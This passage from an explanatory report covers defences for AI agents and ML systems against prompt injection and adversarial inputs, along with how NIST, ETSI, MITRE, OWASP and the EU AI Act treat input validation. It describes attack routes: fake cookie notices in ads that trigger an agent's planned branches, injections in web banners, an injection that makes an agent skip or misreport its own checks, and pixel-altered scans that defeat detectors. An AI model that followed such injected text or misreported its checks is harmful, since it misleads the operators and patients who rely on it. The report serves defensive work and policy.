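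Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder to protect, because the planner can't know what will appear. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write branches in advance for situations such as a cookie notice. Plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with 4 on AgentDojo, and the method kept up to 57% of leading models' performance. An attacker can't add a branch, but a fake cookie notice in an advertisement can trigger an existing one and make the agent click.

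### Sandboxes and signed data

A sandbox limits what an agent can reach if a check on its tool calls fails. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend giving the agent only the tools and network connections it needs, and replacing general commands with restricted ones. For example, the Unix `find` command can also run programs on the files it finds, so an agent that only needs to search should get a tool that can't run programs. A sandbox doesn't protect data that the agent legitimately receives, so an agent that analyses salaries can still reveal them in a chart.

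A system also needs to know who wrote a text to decide how much influence to give it. A digital signature can establish this. The sender uses a secret key to compute a code from the message, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the message came from the secret key's owner and hasn't changed. An assistant could then accept new bank details only from a record signed by the supplier, and ignore any in an ordinary email.

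A valid signature doesn't make the content true or safe, since the supplier may be dishonest or someone may have stolen the key. A genuine website may carry text from strangers. Li and colleagues put their web-page attacks in advertising banners because an honest site owner wouldn't attack visitors but might sell space to someone who would. A system should therefore treat the advertisement and the owner's text as separate sources, even if they arrive on the same page.

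### Finding and undoing the damage

If an attack succeeds, the operator can use logs to find which actions followed from the bad input, especially if the logs record the source of each value as CaMeL's tags do. The operator can then try to reverse those actions. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes the agent's context, which software can always cut back to an earlier point, from changes to the outside world, which software can only sometimes undo.

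The system can snapshot files before each action and restore them later. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores both the agent's context and its environment. Restoring only the files would leave the attacker's instruction in the context, where the agent might follow it again.

Other actions have to be undone by a second action, such as cancelling a hotel booking. *POLAR* (2026) describes an earlier system, SagaLLM, that prepares these undo actions when it plans a task and runs them in reverse order if something fails. Cancelling may still cost money, and some effects are permanent. *Parallax* (2026) notes that snapshots can't recall a sent email or a published message, and recommends human approval for irreversible actions outside the system. Developers can also make more actions reversible, for instance by moving files to a bin instead of deleting them or holding outgoing email for ten minutes.

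### Usefulness against predictability

The main objection to these designs is that they reduce performance and require extra work. Besides failing some tasks, CaMeL was significantly slower than simple filters in the tests in *ToolFence* (2026). Somebody also has to write the rules and keep them up to date. Willison admires CaMeL but is uneasy about any design that makes ordinary users think about security policies.

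Good rules can reduce the number of approval prompts. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), agents that tracked where data came from requested human approval 1.5 to 2.6 times less often than an agent that didn't, while completing the same share of tasks. Planning around the rules from the start cut requests by a factor of up to 2.9.

Supporters reply that these designs fail in more predictable ways than detectors. Willison considers catching 99% of attacks a failing grade in security. With a fixed plan and data rules, developers can often work out in advance which attacks remain possible. Garby and colleagues found that four independently built systems had nearly the same few failures on AgentDojo. Some occurred when the user told the agent to act on a document that an attacker could change, and others came from how the benchmark scores attacks.

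This predictability depends on correct software and sensible rules, and the leak between agents shows how easily a designer can miss a path. But a company that knows its assistant is vulnerable when paying bills from files can require a phone call before any payment to a new account. The company can't prepare in the same way for wording that fools a detector, because nobody knows that wording until an attacker finds it.

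## What do standards and laws require?

Most of the measures described so far are voluntary for private companies. Standards bodies in the US and Europe publish detailed requirements for checking inputs, but few companies outside government work have to follow them. The EU's AI Act binds private companies, but its rules for high-risk systems will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Neither the standards nor the Act requires a system to catch a minimum share of bad inputs.

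### The US catalogue of controls

*Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), often shortened to SP 800-53, is a catalogue of security measures from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its control SI-10 covers input validation. An organisation lists the inputs it will check, then checks properties such as length, numerical range and permitted values. In NIST's example, a field accepts only numbers from 1 to 100, so "387", "abc" and "%K%" are all invalid. An update to the catalogue in August 2025 left SI-10 unchanged.

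An organisation can add any of six enhancements to the basic control:

- Let a few authorised people override the check, and audit each time they do.
- Correct validation errors and their underlying causes by a set deadline.
- Verify that the system responds to invalid inputs in a predictable, documented way.
- Take account of how one component's response to a bad input affects other components.
- Accept inputs only from trusted sources or in approved formats.
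- Prevent injection, for example with parameterised queries.

The third would have helped Cloudflare, whose software had no planned response to an oversized file. But NIST's standard set of controls for systems where a failure could do serious harm includes the basic control and none of its enhancements.

Under a separate control, SI-11, error messages should contain what people need to correct the problem but nothing an attacker could exploit, and only chosen staff or roles should see them. NIST's examples of exploitable information include details of how the software works and passwords mistakenly typed into the username field.

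NIST overstates what the checks in SI-10 can do when it writes that input validation "ensures accurate and correct inputs". For example, a 13-year-old who gives their age as 34 passes every check.

US federal agencies have to follow the catalogue. Private companies can choose to, but some other organisations have to because of who they work for. The FedRAMP programme requires cloud services for federal agencies to validate all inputs and document any exceptions, according to Cloudaware's *SI-10 Information Input Validation (M)(H)*. myctrl.tools' *SI-10 Information Input Validation* lists the same rule for the Defense Department's cloud services. Texas required the control by July 2023, according to Tarleton State University's *SI-10*.

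The FedRAMP rule is stricter than SI-10 because a provider can't leave an input off its list. But the rule doesn't define a valid prompt. A provider could limit a prompt's length and character set and reasonably claim to have validated it, though most prompt injections would pass those checks.

NIST (2026) has started to adapt the catalogue to AI. A draft outline from January proposes SI-10 and its enhancements on predictable behaviour and trusted sources for predictive AI, such as a system that screens job candidates' CVs. The list omits the enhancement on injection, but NIST describes the list as incomplete and plans separate volumes on generative AI and agents. It aims to finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources. In October 2026, the January outline was still the latest draft on the project's website, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*. The project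 replaced "AI" with "Super Intelligence" in its name that month to comply with an executive order.

### Guidance written for AI

ETSI, a European standards organisation, published a specification for AI security in 2025. Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Unveils New Baseline Requirements for Securing AI* describes its 13 principles, which cover a system's life from design to disposal. In December 2025 ETSI adopted a successor, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), as a full European standard. It also has 13 principles. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt the standard, but companies don't have to follow it. Estonia's standards body lists no EU law connected to the standard (EVS, 2025).

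A company that follows the standard must design its AI systems to withstand "adversarial AI attacks, unexpected inputs and AI system failure". It must check and clean the data and inputs it has access to, and do so again when it revises the model in response to feedback. ETSI also requires security testing before release, but only recommends that the testers be independent.

ETSI gives more attention than NIST to what people are told. It requires developers who find a threat they can't resolve to tell the organisation that runs the system, which must then tell its users. Users must also get guidance on the system's limitations and likely failures. If a company relies on human oversight to reduce a risk, it must build and verify technical measures to support that oversight. ETSI uses "system operator" to mean the organisation that deploys the system, such as a hospital, rather than the person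 who uses it, such as a radiologist.

MITRE's ATLAS is a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems and ways to reduce them. One of its measures, AML.M0033, covers the tools and data sources that AI agents use. PromptRiskDB's copy of the entry recommends a common data format, schema validation, checks for leaks of sensitive information, and removal of possible injections or unsafe code. It also recommends running the checks outside the agent. This is good advice because an injection that takes control of an agent could make it skip or misreport its own checks.

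OWASP's AI Exchange, the source of the guidance on anomalous inputs described earlier, also covers attackers who make repeated attempts. It recommends logging how people use the model, limiting how often they can use it, looking for suspicious series of inputs, and hiding the model's confidence scores.

Neither MITRE's advice nor OWASP's is binding. ETSI refers to both, so a company that follows the European standard is likely to come across them, but it can meet the standard without using either.

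### Which systems the EU AI Act covers, and when

The AI Act sorts systems by risk, and Articles 10, 14 and 15 apply only to high-risk ones. These include systems for sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring. They also include AI that is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, if the product needs an outside assessment. Annex I lists the relevant product laws, which cover products such as medical devices, lifts and toys.

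The EU postponed the rules in July 2026 because the technical standards that companies need were late. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the rules now apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026, and to Annex I products from 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027.

Systems already on the market by those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly. A hospital that buys a model in early 2028 could therefore use it for years without the rules applying. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

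The amendment also moved machinery out of the group of products to which the Act's requirements apply directly. AI medical devices remain in that group, as the law firm Taylor Wessing confirms. However, Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation* (2026) reports that a separate European Commission proposal from December 2025 to simplify medical-device law could exempt them from the high-risk requirements.

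Even without a new law, the Commission can limit parts of Articles 9 to 15 where existing product law gives equal protection. Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the amendment, gives 2 August 2027 as the deadline for specifying these cases. Under the amendment, products that meet certain conditions of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will also count as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements. Medical devices can't qualify this way because the Cyber Resilience Act doesn't cover them.

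### What Articles 10, 14 and 15 ask for

Article 10 sets quality criteria for training, validation and testing data. "Validation data" here means the data that developers use to tune a model, so the article doesn't require a check on each input once the system is in use. Article 26 partly fills this gap by requiring an organisation that uses a high-risk system to make sure that input data under its control is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose.

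Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers, the companies that develop high-risk AI systems or sell them under their own name, to design those systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to notice anomalies, ignore or reverse its output, and stop it. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. The article has no rules on what warnings should contain or how often they may be wrong, though both seem to affect whether people act on them.

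Article 15 sets separate requirements for accidents and attacks. The European Commission's *Article 15* summarises the first as resilience to "errors, inconsistencies and faults". The second is resilience to attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter a system's use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against poisoned training data and inputs designed to cause a mistake.

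Machine-learning researchers often use "robustness" for both problems, while the Act puts attacks under cybersecurity. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte et al., 2025) tries to connect the legal terms with the technical ones and finds shortcomings in the Act's provisions. One possible gap concerns authorised users, since it's unclear how far the Act's wording about third parties covers a doctor who alters scans to justify more treatment.

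An EU rule that took effect on 2 December 2026 may require some companies to screen inputs. It bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems intended for this purpose. It also covers other systems if users can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material without significant technical changes, and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

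In its explanatory notes to the rule, the European Union lists prompt guardrails and content filters as possible safeguards. Adequate safeguards must match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the misuse or sufficiently reduce its likelihood, including when users try to get around them in foreseeable ways. Testing with only old, fixed jailbreaks would probably not be enough. But the notes give no success rate, and people will disagree about what "sufficiently" means.

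### Comparing the requirements

The table covers both binding requirements and recommendations.

| Text | Format checks | Attacks | Messages to operators | Proof that it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST, SI-10 and SI-11 | check listed inputs | prevent injection (optional) | errors explain what to correct | verify responses to invalid inputs (optional) |
| ETSI | check and clean data and inputs | withstand attacks on AI | explain limits, failures and unresolved threats | security tests before release |
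| MITRE, AML.M0033 | common format and schema | remove possible injections | not covered | not covered |
| OWASP | detect invalid or unusual inputs | limit and monitor use | logs that help staff find incidents | set alarm thresholds on normal use |
| EU AI Act | resilience to errors, with no specific check | appropriate measures | instructions, and the means to intervene | technical documents and formal assessment |

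The EU has the most demanding process for proving compliance. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must document how the system complies. For many medical devices, an outside body then assesses compliance. The instructions must state the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity for which the provider tested the system, so a hospital can at least compare products.

### A hospital that receives two bad scans

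Suppose a hospital uses a model to find collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. A staff member exports one scan as an ordinary photograph instead of a medical image file. A week later, someone with access to the image store alters a few pixels in another scan so that the model misses a collapsed lung.

A simple format check catches the first scan. Under SI-10, a hospital that lists scans among its checked inputs has to run such a check, and under SI-11 the error message should help staff export the file correctly. A US veterans' hospital has to follow these controls because it belongs to a federal agency, but a private hospital does not. ETSI's standard also requires a check, but leaves the details to the company. AML.M0033 applies only if the model is part of an agent's workflow.

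From August 2028, the AI Act would require a newly sold model to be resilient to such mistakes. The provider could comply by rejecting the file, converting it, or sending it to a radiologist, although conversion might remove details that the model needs.

The second scan passes the format check because the file is valid and every pixel has a permitted value. The hospital could therefore meet the basic requirement of SI-10 and still miss the collapsed lung. Accepting scans only from trusted sources would help if each scanner signed its images and the hospital checked the signatures. But this enhancement is optional, and NIST lets the organisation decide which sources to trust.

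ETSI's requirement to withstand attacks covers the altered scan, but ETSI doesn't specify how large a change the model must tolerate or how skilled an attacker it must resist. Nobody could meet the requirement if it were taken literally, and ETSI acknowledges that some risk will remain despite the controls. OWASP's advice to limit use may not help, because an attacker with a similar model could prepare the scan on that model and submit it only once.

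Article 15 of the AI Act addresses this kind of attack most directly, but the provider's measures need only be appropriate to the risks and circumstances, which the law firm Lewis Silkin describes as an element of proportionality. Article 14 gives a radiologist the means to overrule the model, but the radiologist may have no reason to look more closely if the altered scan raises no alarm.

The choice of test could therefore decide whether the model appears safe. Carlini and Wagner found that a detector can do well against older attacks and still miss nearly all attacks from someone who knows how it works. A provider could truthfully report only the result against older attacks, and the Act doesn't explicitly require the harder test against an informed attacker. An assessor could ask for that test, but has no agreed benchmark to cite. Article 15 requires the Commission to encourage the development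 of benchmarks, and Nolte and colleagues intend their analysis to inform that work.

There are good reasons not to set a fixed detection rate in law, since the right rate depends on how serious a mistake would be, and a new attack can make an old score meaningless. But a technical standard could require providers to test against attackers who know the defence, and to publish the false-positive rate along with the share of attacks caught. A hospital could then compare two products by the same measures, and providers would still be free to choose how to protect their models.
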